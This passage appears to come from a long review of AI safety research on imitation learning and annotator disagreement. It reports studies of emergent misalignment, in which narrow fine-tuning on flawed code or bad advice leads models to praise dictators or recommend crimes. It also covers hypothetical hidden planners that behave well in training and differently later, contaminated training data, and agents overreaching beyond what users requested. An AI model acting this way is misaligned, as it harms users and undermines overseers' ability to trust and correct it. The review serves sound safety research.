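| Pay the new account | 5% | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | – | – | 20% |

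The average allows the dangerous payment because one model allows it, but the pessimistic imitator rules it out because two models rule it out. The pessimistic imitator also refers a fifth of cases to the clerk.

A setting called α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the correct model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it is kept forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w therefore makes this probability at least 99%.

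As long as the correct model is on the list, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's divergence from the demonstrator is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so the KL budget that Cohen and colleagues set relative to the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. An agent with a finite budget therefore never does anything the demonstrator never does. This closes the gap in Theorem 1, provided that the agent may decline to act when no action has enough support.

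The imitator also asks for help less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this by simulating a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The simulation used about half a million possible models of the agent's preferences. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the cases that needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

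The proved limit on asking is far weaker than that result. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time. For the travel example, if every model starts with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. An imitator that asked at every step would have reached a sum of only 32,768. The theorem therefore guarantees that questions will eventually become rare, but it gives no useful estimate of when.

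Other obstacles to using the method are harder. The list of models must contain the true demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Designers also have no general way to estimate w, which they need in order to choose α. Nobody knows how to do the calculation efficiently for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the list, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the group might miss the same possibility.

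Pessimism also guards only against mistakes in modelling the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is everyone who writes on the web, some of whom commit fraud, then the correct model gives fraud some probability and the pessimistic imitator may permit it. The developers still have to decide whose behaviour the agent should imitate.

### Imitation without a reward

All of these dangers involve an agent that seeks a reward. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that imitation alone would probably not lead to human extinction, even with very advanced AI. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, so the paper argues that better imitators are less likely to do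 this.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six counterarguments, one of which closely resembles their own theorem about anchored agents. Krueger (2019) suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be simpler than "achieve this goal as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that even the most thorough human planning looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success, and that an advanced imitator would distinguish the two. They add that a model representing people as human in most situations and as perfect optimisers in a few would be needlessly complicated.

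This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the theorem needs only a small probability. Suppose the model gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that people turn into optimisers after some event. A pure imitator would follow that hypothesis once in a million such events. An anchored agent that maximises reward could follow it every time, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 13.8 nats. The same model can therefore be unsafe as a reference policy even if it is safe to sample from.

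Another counterargument is that a network trained to imitate people might develop a hidden planner with its own goals, which imitates well during training so that it can act differently later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would add nothing to the predictions except its approval of the part of the network that does the imitating, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They accept that this argument isn't conclusive.

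Their argument is persuasive about total control, because the demonstrators have never done anything close to it. It is much less reassuring about ordinary harms, because people do invent suppliers and steal money, and an excellent imitation of a large population would sometimes do so too.

The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes using a much smaller and better-chosen group of people. They would be happy, try to follow instructions, and live in a house with a computer, responding to whatever appeared on it. A model would learn their joint policy, and many fast copies of the model might then do enough useful work to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI system.

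One critic argued that the model might learn superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning. The post's author replied that the records would quickly rule out any model whose plans involved taking over the world. The critic called this a very good argument, but was thinking of a neural network, not an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in the meantime. Commenters also pointed out that people may themselves be unsafe in extreme circumstances, and that building a convincing copy of a household could take longer than building the dangerous systems it is meant to prevent.

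### Asking for someone exceptional

A language model can imitate many kinds of author, so a user can describe the one they want. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that asks for a good person's plan for a task. The model might imitate someone who thinks they are good but isn't. Asking for someone "good and extremely capable" adds the risks that come with ability. For example, a well-meaning biologist might invent something that makes pandemics easier to engineer.

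The larger problem is that the request selects from parts of the pool that contain few people. Suppose the model gives a weight of one in a million to brilliant and careful biologists, and one in ten million to characters that write like them, such as a deceptive AI in a novel, posing as a biologist. In ordinary use, neither appears often enough to matter. But once the prompt has excluded everyone else, the impostors write about 9% of the answers. Selecting the best of many answers could raise that share if the impostors' answers score well.

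Cohen and Hutter give a partial answer in their response to an argument about stories. A novelist writing about a superintelligent machine doesn't know how to take over the world, so the machine's lines won't contain a plan that works. By the same reasoning, the fictional impostor should be no more capable than its author. This limits what a pure imitator can do, but a reward-seeking agent needs only the character's willingness from its authors and can search for plans they never found. The impostor could also do harm that requires no unusual ability.

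Asking a language model to imitate an exceptional person therefore has the same drawback as asking a chess model to play at a rating of 4000, since the records contain little or no such behaviour. Asking it to imitate an ordinary careful professional is safer for that reason, but gives up some ability.

### How a narrow lesson can change the author

Example answers can also change which kind of author a model imitates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises a case that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When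 the examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

One explanation is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about their author. Someone who quietly supplies unsafe code is probably careless or malicious in other ways, and the pretraining text contains many such people and characters. Another explanation is that training changes parts of the network that also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues to support an explanation closer to the second, that the model becomes broadly harmful because training can produce general harm more easily than harm confined to one subject.

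Nadaf's experiments favour the first explanation. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The model's internal activity differed between the two readings in a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this pattern from its activity, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

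The result has important limits. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked more than a character. Nadaf looked for the pattern in a model that had already been fine-tuned, so it's unclear whether the pattern came from pretraining. In his own runs with flawed code, the "security course" version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the plain version, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found didn't appear at this scale.

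Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some evidence about where the effect begins. They used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. This worked both for pretrained models and for models already trained to follow instructions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched directly for the authors behind a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17–35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then identified features of the networks' activity that fine-tuning had strengthened. In the strongest case, amplifying a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers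 62% of the time, but only a fifth of the selected features had any such effect.

Next they searched a million web documents for the passages that most activated the harmful features. These were often stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these passages didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same content did. So the misaligned character may come from villains in web fiction, but something about the form or wording of the examples seems to trigger it. Vetter and colleagues note that language models wrote every dataset known to cause the effect, which is a good reason for developers to check model-written examples at least as carefully as human-written ones.

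### One careless contractor among forty

The harmful datasets in these experiments had 5,000 to 6,000 examples, fewer than half as many as InstructGPT's fine-tuning set. A fine-tuning set that small can therefore change a model's character if all the examples are bad. A more realistic danger is one careless contractor among 40, who would supply about 320 of InstructGPT's 12,700 examples if everyone wrote equally many.

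Mixing bad examples with good ones may hide the damage without removing it. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on such mixtures looked normal in general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad examples. Later fine-tuning on harmless data had the same effect. If one contractor in a mostly careful pool is careless, the reference policy could pass its safety tests and still behave badly on that contractor's subject. Developers would be more likely to notice if they recorded who wrote each example and tested the model on each person's kind of work.

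How the bad examples are spread across subjects also matters. Nadaf divided a fixed number of them among four subjects and found more general misalignment than when they all covered one subject, even after allowing for the greater variety. This makes sense if the model infers what its author is like, because bad advice on medicine, money and sport is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on medicine alone. Several contractors who are each careless about a different subject could then do more damage than one contractor who contributes the same number of bad examples on one subject, because the model may attribute all their faults to a single author who is worse than any of them.

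### Choosing the pretraining text

Developers could try to prevent this by removing harmful characters from the pretraining text or adding better ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea with text about AI systems. Some of its models were trained on a collection without such text, and another was given extra examples of well-behaved AI. These choices changed the models' default behaviour, and some models had substantially lower rates of misalignment. But all four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and their worst answers were about equally extreme.

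The filter covered only discussion of AI, so the models could still have learned about reckless and malicious people from everything else. A broader filter might do better. In an experiment with artificial data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining data showed the misaligned way of doing a task. On a difficult task, more of this data made later misalignment spread further. The ratio of misalignment in other domains to misalignment in the original domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. On an easy task, the amount had little effect, perhaps because the model could learn the bad behaviour from the fine-tuning examples alone.

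A better default is worth having for an anchored agent, even if later training could undo it. If the improvement survives fine-tuning, it would protect a quantilizer much more than an agent with a KL budget, just as reducing a careless player's weight does.

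## What datasets with many annotators show about disagreement over safe behaviour

Developers can't vet everyone who wrote a language model's training text, but they can show the model's behaviour to *annotators*, who rate or label it as acceptable or not without performing it themselves. InstructGPT's contractors both demonstrated and rated behaviour, but many safety datasets contain only ratings.

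Ratings are evidence of what people would accept, so they can't replace demonstrations as evidence of what people would do. Ten clerks might all accept paying a familiar supplier without a phone call, yet nine of them might phone anyway. A reference policy needs the probability of each action, and the ratings alone wouldn't reveal that the clerks usually phone. Designers can still use ratings to remove demonstrations that people object to and to assess actions that nobody has demonstrated.

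### Judging and acting

No study seems to have asked the same people to judge an agent's actions and then do the same work themselves. The closest comparisons come from experiments on permissions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 American adults to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants chose which data the assistant would need for a request and decided whether to share particular items. Even when they correctly judged an item unnecessary, they shared it 37.6% of the time. Because the assistant was imaginary, these decisions show what participants said they would share, which may differ from what they would share in practice.

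Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to observing how people behave. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the consequence, forbid it or make the agent ask first, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. About 60% of the overreaching actions in this group still went through, and participants had approved nine in ten of those. People who decided on each action separately, without writing rules, blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreaching actions.

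These participants' rules therefore make them look more careful than their approvals do. But the approvals may be a poor guide to what they wanted, because people can approve work when they have missed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent's coding work. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about equally confident whether or not a task's defects were easy to catch.

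Language models show a similar gap. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions in 48 scenarios and then carry out the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model that gives cautious ratings may not give cautious demonstrations.

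### DICES and PRISM

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to tell a common view from an unusual one. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more. Raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into unsafe replies. One part of DICES covers 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. For the other part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast.

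Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 among the raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more countries. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Since everyone wrote their own prompts, PRISM can't be used to measure directly how often two people disagree about the same reply.

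The choice of people affects which model wins. In data from Kirk and colleagues, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. They also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to be worse off than when 100 representative people chose. A group of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the whole sample than a representative group did, but worse for people who weren't white. American participants chose even the most popular model as their favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

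### How much depends on demographic group

Differences between demographic groups account for only a small part of this variation. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets with a model that splits each rating into parts:

$$H_{ij}=\beta_0+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is person i's rating of item j, $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how strict that person generally is and $v_j$ is how unsafe the item generally seems. The remainder, $\epsilon_{ij}$, includes slips and disagreements specific to that item. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in strictness disappeared when they added each person's background to the model.

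For the 990 DICES conversations, age, gender and ethnicity accounted for 7.4% of the differences in annotators' general strictness. Separately, cultural zone (a grouping of countries by the values people report in surveys) accounted for 7.6%. The figures for PRISM were 2.7% and 1.4%. These characteristics must account for a smaller share of all disagreement, because differences in strictness are only part of it. If strictness made up a quarter of the total variation, 7.4% of it would be less than 2% of the total.

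Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *PluriHarms*, where 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Raters' characteristics, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when interactions between characteristics were included. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the preferable action in written scenarios. People in different demographic groups were similarly likely to favour actions that showed a particular trait.

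Members of the same demographic group differ so much that a designer who recruits by demographic quota will capture little of the variation between people. But small average differences between groups can hide large gaps on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of a comment attacking the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with more secular values found it harmful, while all five from countries with more traditional values did.

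### What annotators get to choose from

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, like DICES, has many people judge the same items, but it records which replies they prefer, not which they consider safe. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose from the same four replies.

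Annotators can only accept what someone shows them, which is the most useful lesson here for choosing demonstrators. In a separate survey, researchers offered 15,000 people replies written to reflect different values. The usual English replies of 21 language models matched only 41% of the American participants' preferences. When a model generated four replies in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking one model for four replies with diverse values raised that share to 60%.

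The same problem affects ratings of an agent's actions. If the clerks always either phone the supplier or pay at once, annotators who review their records can't express a preference for asking the supplier to sign a form. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the reference policy gives that action zero probability.

### Judging what software agents do

People also disagree about when an agent should act without asking. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's full set of 156 scenarios, each proposing one action. For each scenario, they chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and chose three different labels for seven.

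Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, for example, the agent moves a meeting after the user asks it either to move the meeting or only to check the calendar for conflicts. The students voted to let the agent act 80.6% of the time when the user had requested the action and 52.8% when the user hadn't. The ten models were much stricter, and acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often without a request. A majority vote of these students would therefore let an agent do many things the user hadn't requested, although the scenarios that tested this were few and similar.

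Annotators agree much more on what a tool can do than on whether an agent should act. Three annotators labelled 120 tools for Yan by the type of action each could perform, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.88. The students' agreement on whether an agent should act was 0.54. The tasks and people were different, but it makes sense that people agree more readily on whether a tool deletes files than on when an agent may use it.

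Giving annotators a written policy doesn't eliminate disagreement either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged 120 episodes and disagreed about some aspect of 62. They found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had complied with the policy, though both had read it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes an AI agent that was told to send performance dates to a booking agent but also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human annotator thought this exceeded the instruction, while an AI judge treated the extra details as harmless context.

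Benchmarks often leave out cases that have no single clear answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and four more because several labels were defensible. Dropping them is reasonable when scoring models against a right answer, but it removes the cases where an agent most needs to know how people disagree.

### Separating noise from real differences

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same label. Two reviewers checked 200 of the tool calls from Pochampally's experiment to see whether they carried out the intended action. They agreed on 97.0% of them, but by their estimates 93.9% and 96.0% of calls did so. Two people who said "yes" that often at random would agree with probability

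$$p_e = 0.939\times0.960+0.061\times0.040\approx0.904.$$

*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.970-0.904}{1-0.904}\approx0.69,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works for more than two people. The three students' pairwise agreement on the four labels was about 66%, and their alpha was 0.44.

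Neither measure shows why people disagree. They may have slipped, the item may be ambiguous, or they may hold different views. Asking people to rate the same item twice helps to identify slips. Suppose annotators repeat their own answer 90% of the time, but two different annotators agree only 70% of the time. If slips are independent and equally common, two people with the same view disagree 10% of the time, and two with opposite views disagree 90% of the time. Let d be the share of pairs with opposite views. Then

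$$0.9d+0.1(1-d)=0.3,$$

so d is 0.25. A quarter of pairs really do hold different views, and slips account for the rest of the disagreement.

The American part of DICES doesn't allow this calculation. It has 43,050 rows, one for each pairing of the 123 original raters with the 350 conversations, so nobody rated a conversation twice. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from noise. Their scoring may also magnify mistakes, because a single "yes" to any of 16 questions labels a conversation unsafe. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to a random 2% of the questions would label about 28% of safe conversations unsafe.

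To see whether views differ by group, researchers divide agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else. The ratio is 1 if membership makes no difference. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which studied ratings of images, the highest ratio for a broad group was 1.11, for Black raters. Average agreement within groups was 0.25, so raters disagreed a lot even within a relatively united group.

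Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the items being labelled. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators across several text-labelling studies. In the more reliable studies, the models' agreement with a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that had divided the other people. Better instructions might resolve some of these cases, but they wouldn't remove a difference in values.

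### Ten annotators and one action

Suppose an invoice arrives with changed bank details, and the payments assistant posts them in a chat channel that the whole office can read, in case someone recognises them. Ten annotators judge this action. Seven are clerks, who accept it. The other three run small businesses that supply the firm, and they object because their own details could be posted too.

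A majority vote permits the action. A rule that bars anything with three or more objections forbids it, as does a rule that at least half of each group must accept. An average score could permit or forbid it, depending on how strongly the suppliers object. Suppose the pass mark is 5 out of 10 and the clerks, who mildly approve, give the action 6. If the suppliers give it 0, the average is 4.2 and the action fails. If they give it 3, the average is 5.1 and it passes.

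The table also applies the four rules to other actions, with each acceptance scored as 6 and each objection as 0.

| Action | Clerks who accept | Suppliers who accept | Majority vote | Average of at least 5 | Fewer than three objections | Half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the details in the office channel | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Phone the supplier on a Sunday | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
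| Delay the payment for two weeks | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Phone on a weekday, then pay | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Posting the details and phoning on a Sunday each got seven acceptances, so the totals don't show that only one of them divides the groups. Seeing that requires a record of who objected.

The number of people from each group also affects the average. With 30 clerks and three suppliers, the average score for posting the details would rise to 5.5 and the action would pass. The suppliers would be no happier with it, but their views would count for less, just as a clerk with few records has little influence on a linear pool. The minimum for each group would still block the action.

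However, that rule is sensitive to noise when groups are small. Suppose every annotator finds an action acceptable but objects by mistake 10% of the time. At least two people in a group of three will then object 2.8% of the time. With 20 such groups, the rule would bar 43% of acceptable actions. Giving every annotator a veto, which is similar to using a geometric pool, would be stricter. Designers who want to protect small groups should therefore recruit more people from each and ask some of them to rate the same action again.

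A mistaken "allowed" label can be worse for an anchored agent than you would expect from the vote, because the reward may make a rare action common. The annotators judged only whether it was acceptable to take the action once.

### Who is missing

These datasets can only show disagreement among the people they recruit. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographic details and where they came from. Only three covered more than ten countries. PRISM's recruitment aimed to be broad, but its participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The datasets on agents draw on narrower groups. Wu and colleagues recruited only Americans, and Pochampally's three annotators were all students with experience of AI.

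To estimate what a narrow pool of annotators might miss, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups according to two measures of their values. They then looked for items that only one group would probably judge unsafe, since these would pass as safe if that group were left out. Such items made up 10.9–13.9% of the four largest datasets they could test. In DICES, 130 of the 990 conversations were of this kind.

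The estimate is rough because a group needed only three ratings of an item to count, so chance could produce some of the apparent differences. A stricter threshold reduced the overall rate to about 3%. Even 3% would be a serious gap if the items involved severe harm. Recruiting by country would also miss people such as the three suppliers, who live in the same place as the clerks but face different consequences.

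### Predicting each annotator

A model trained on majority labels learns only that posting the bank details is acceptable. A model that predicts each annotator's answer preserves the suppliers' objections, so designers can choose or change the aggregation rule later. This requires enough data from each person, but Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual annotators significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings.

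Wu and colleagues tested how much individual history helps predict permissions. They used only firm decisions, in which a participant told the assistant always or never to share an item.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics and stated attitudes only | 66.9% |
| Also their decisions on 1–4 requests | 77.7% |
| Also their decisions on 4–16 requests | 85.1% |

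Participants chose to share in 69.3% of these decisions, so always guessing "share" would have beaten the model that knew only their background. A few past decisions were far more informative than background. This is good evidence that people differ in stable ways, though part of the improvement in prediction may come from learning about the kinds of data in the requests. *PrivacySIM* (2026) points out that the same participants varied a lot between contexts. For example, a person might share their location with one app but not another.

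Language models are less reliable as substitutes for human raters. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict how raters from each of four groups of countries would judge an item. On the dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. They were more useful for finding items the groups might disagree on, so that people could then rate those items.

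Asking one model to play several annotators doesn't solve the problem. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers gave models the profiles and writing of individual experts, including their doctoral dissertations, and asked the models to imitate those experts. The predictions varied little between experts. They varied more between models from different companies, but that variation is no evidence that the models represented different people's views.

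Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models got worse at predicting disagreement when they used the kind of reasoning learned from problems with automatically checkable answers. Simple step-by-step prompting helped models trained on human feedback. A plausible explanation for the decline is that checkable problems usually have one right answer, so a model trained on them learns to look for one even when people are divided.

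### Experts, affected people or a vote

Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority labels with those of trust and safety experts on 350 conversations. The labels differed on 34% of them. In 30%, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. If the experts were right, a majority vote would have wrongly passed that 30% as safe, which is a strong argument for relying on experts when most people can't see the danger. Experts also agree with one another more than the crowd does. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), on average about four out of five experts gave an image the same rating.

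But the DICES experts were in-house staff who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. Their labels may partly reflect company policy, and experts who follow the same guidelines can agree while making the same mistake. The crowd might also have been right to tolerate some of the replies.

People affected by an action may know about harms that neither experts nor a majority would notice, as the suppliers did. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that people do worse when others choose for them. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected and who speaks for them, given how much members of the same group disagree. Affected people can also have interests that conflict with safety. For example, a supplier committing fraud would object to phone calls about changed bank details.

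Voting doesn't require deciding whose knowledge or interests matter most, and it averages out independent mistakes. It works well for questions of taste or convenience. But it can place a serious burden on a few people for a small benefit to many, and people may vote without understanding the consequences.

Barring an acceptable action usually makes an anchored agent only somewhat less useful, while permitting a harmful one can do much more damage. That is a good reason to let either experts or affected people bar actions that could cause serious harm, even when a majority would allow them, and to decide minor matters by vote. The agent could ask its user about the remaining contested actions, but Yan's participants approved many actions they had never requested, so asking offers little protection unless the user can recognise the harm.

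## Combining demonstrators by agreement instead of by averaging

A linear pool permits whatever any one demonstrator does, so a single careless member can make a harmful action available to an anchored agent. Designers can instead permit mainly what the demonstrators have in common. Most research on this uses AI models as the demonstrators, because a program can calculate each model's probability for any given action. The same rules would work for people if designers first trained a separate clone of each person.

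### Staying close to several reference policies at once

A KL-regularised agent usually incurs a penalty for departing from one reference policy. With several references, designers can add up a penalty for each, using weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\prod_i p_i(a)^{\alpha_i}}.$$

The product under the fraction doesn't generally sum to one across actions. Dividing it by its total, F, turns it into the geometric pool g:

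$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,g)-\ln F,\qquad g(a)=\frac{1}{F}\prod_i p_i(a)^{\alpha_i}.$$

F depends only on the references, so the agent cannot change the last term. Penalising the agent's distance from all the references therefore has the same effect as penalising its distance from g. If the agent also seeks a reward, its best policy is g multiplied by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescaled, just as with a single reference.

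Reversing each KL divergence leads to a different pool:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\pi)=C-\sum_a\Big[\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i(a)\Big]\ln\pi(a),$$

where C doesn't depend on the agent. The expression in square brackets is the linear pool, and the sum is smallest when π equals it.

Aminian and colleagues (2025) prove both results in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. They give the first exact solution for the usual direction, where Le and colleagues had earlier solved an approximation.

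Now take 99 careful demonstrators who take a harmful action with probability 0.0001 and one who takes it with probability 0.1. The linear pool takes it with probability 0.0011. With equal weights, the geometric pool's figure before rescaling is

$$0.0001^{0.99}\times0.1^{0.01}\approx0.000107,$$

and rescaling hardly changes it if the demonstrators otherwise behave alike.

Repeated harm also uses up more of an agent's KL budget under the geometric pool. Suppose the agent takes the harmful action in ten consecutive decisions. Its divergence from a linear pool that conditions on the episode so far is 27.6 nats, because after the first harmful action or two that pool mostly predicts the careless demonstrator's behaviour. With the geometric pool, the divergence is 91 nats, because each repetition adds as much as the first.

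The geometric pool works well here because the careless demonstrator has only a hundredth of the weight. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) shows that the geometric pool is much weaker with two references. If one of two models makes a word nine times as likely as before and the other leaves it unchanged, the linear pool makes the word five times as likely and the geometric pool makes it at least three times as likely. A geometric pool rules out an action only if some member gives it a probability of exactly zero, which language models practically never do.

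Experiments with several references haven't been encouraging. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) note that Le and colleagues' published code could handle only two references. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a small language model with seven and tested how well it distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. On one dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, beat every method that combined them. On the other, only one combined method beat the single references, by a small margin. Wu and Echarghaoui suspect that the references pulled the training in contradictory directions. They didn't measure harm, though, so a combination could still be the safer reference.

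### Taking the middle probability

People often use the median to estimate a quantity from several reports when one may be wildly wrong. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) apply the same idea to probabilities in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. For each possible output, they take the median of the probabilities the models give it, then rescale the medians to sum to one. In the example, the median for the harmful action stays at 0.0001 as long as fewer than half of the demonstrators are careless.

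Suppose a majority S of the models is safe, and let U be any set of harmful outputs. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$p_{\text{med}}(U)\le\frac{1}{\Delta}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U),\qquad \Delta=\sum_y\min_{i\in S}p_i(y).$$

Here Δ is the *overlap* of the safe models, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no possible output in common. With a safe majority, each output's median probability lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. The highest is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities for that output. The medians add up to at least Δ, so rescaling multiplies them by at most 1/Δ.

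That last factor can make the guarantee useless. For example, three careful models might each pay an unverified account 0.1% of the time. In the other 99.9% of cases, one phones the supplier, another emails and the third writes a letter. The median probability of phoning is zero, because two of the three never phone, and the same is true of emailing and writing. Only the payment has a median above zero, so after rescaling the combined policy makes it every time. The geometric pool would do the same, because the payment is the only action that all three models ever take.

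Kalai and colleagues mention other drawbacks. Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median distribution, and designers would need to know how much the safe models overlap without knowing which models are safe.

### Consensus sampling

The algorithm that Kalai and colleagues recommend, *consensus sampling*, avoids the problem with rescaling by declining to answer. Designers choose s, the number of the k models that they expect to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. In each attempt, the program picks a model at random and draws an output y from it. It then calculates the probability of y under all k models and accepts y with probability

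$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}.$$

If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains.

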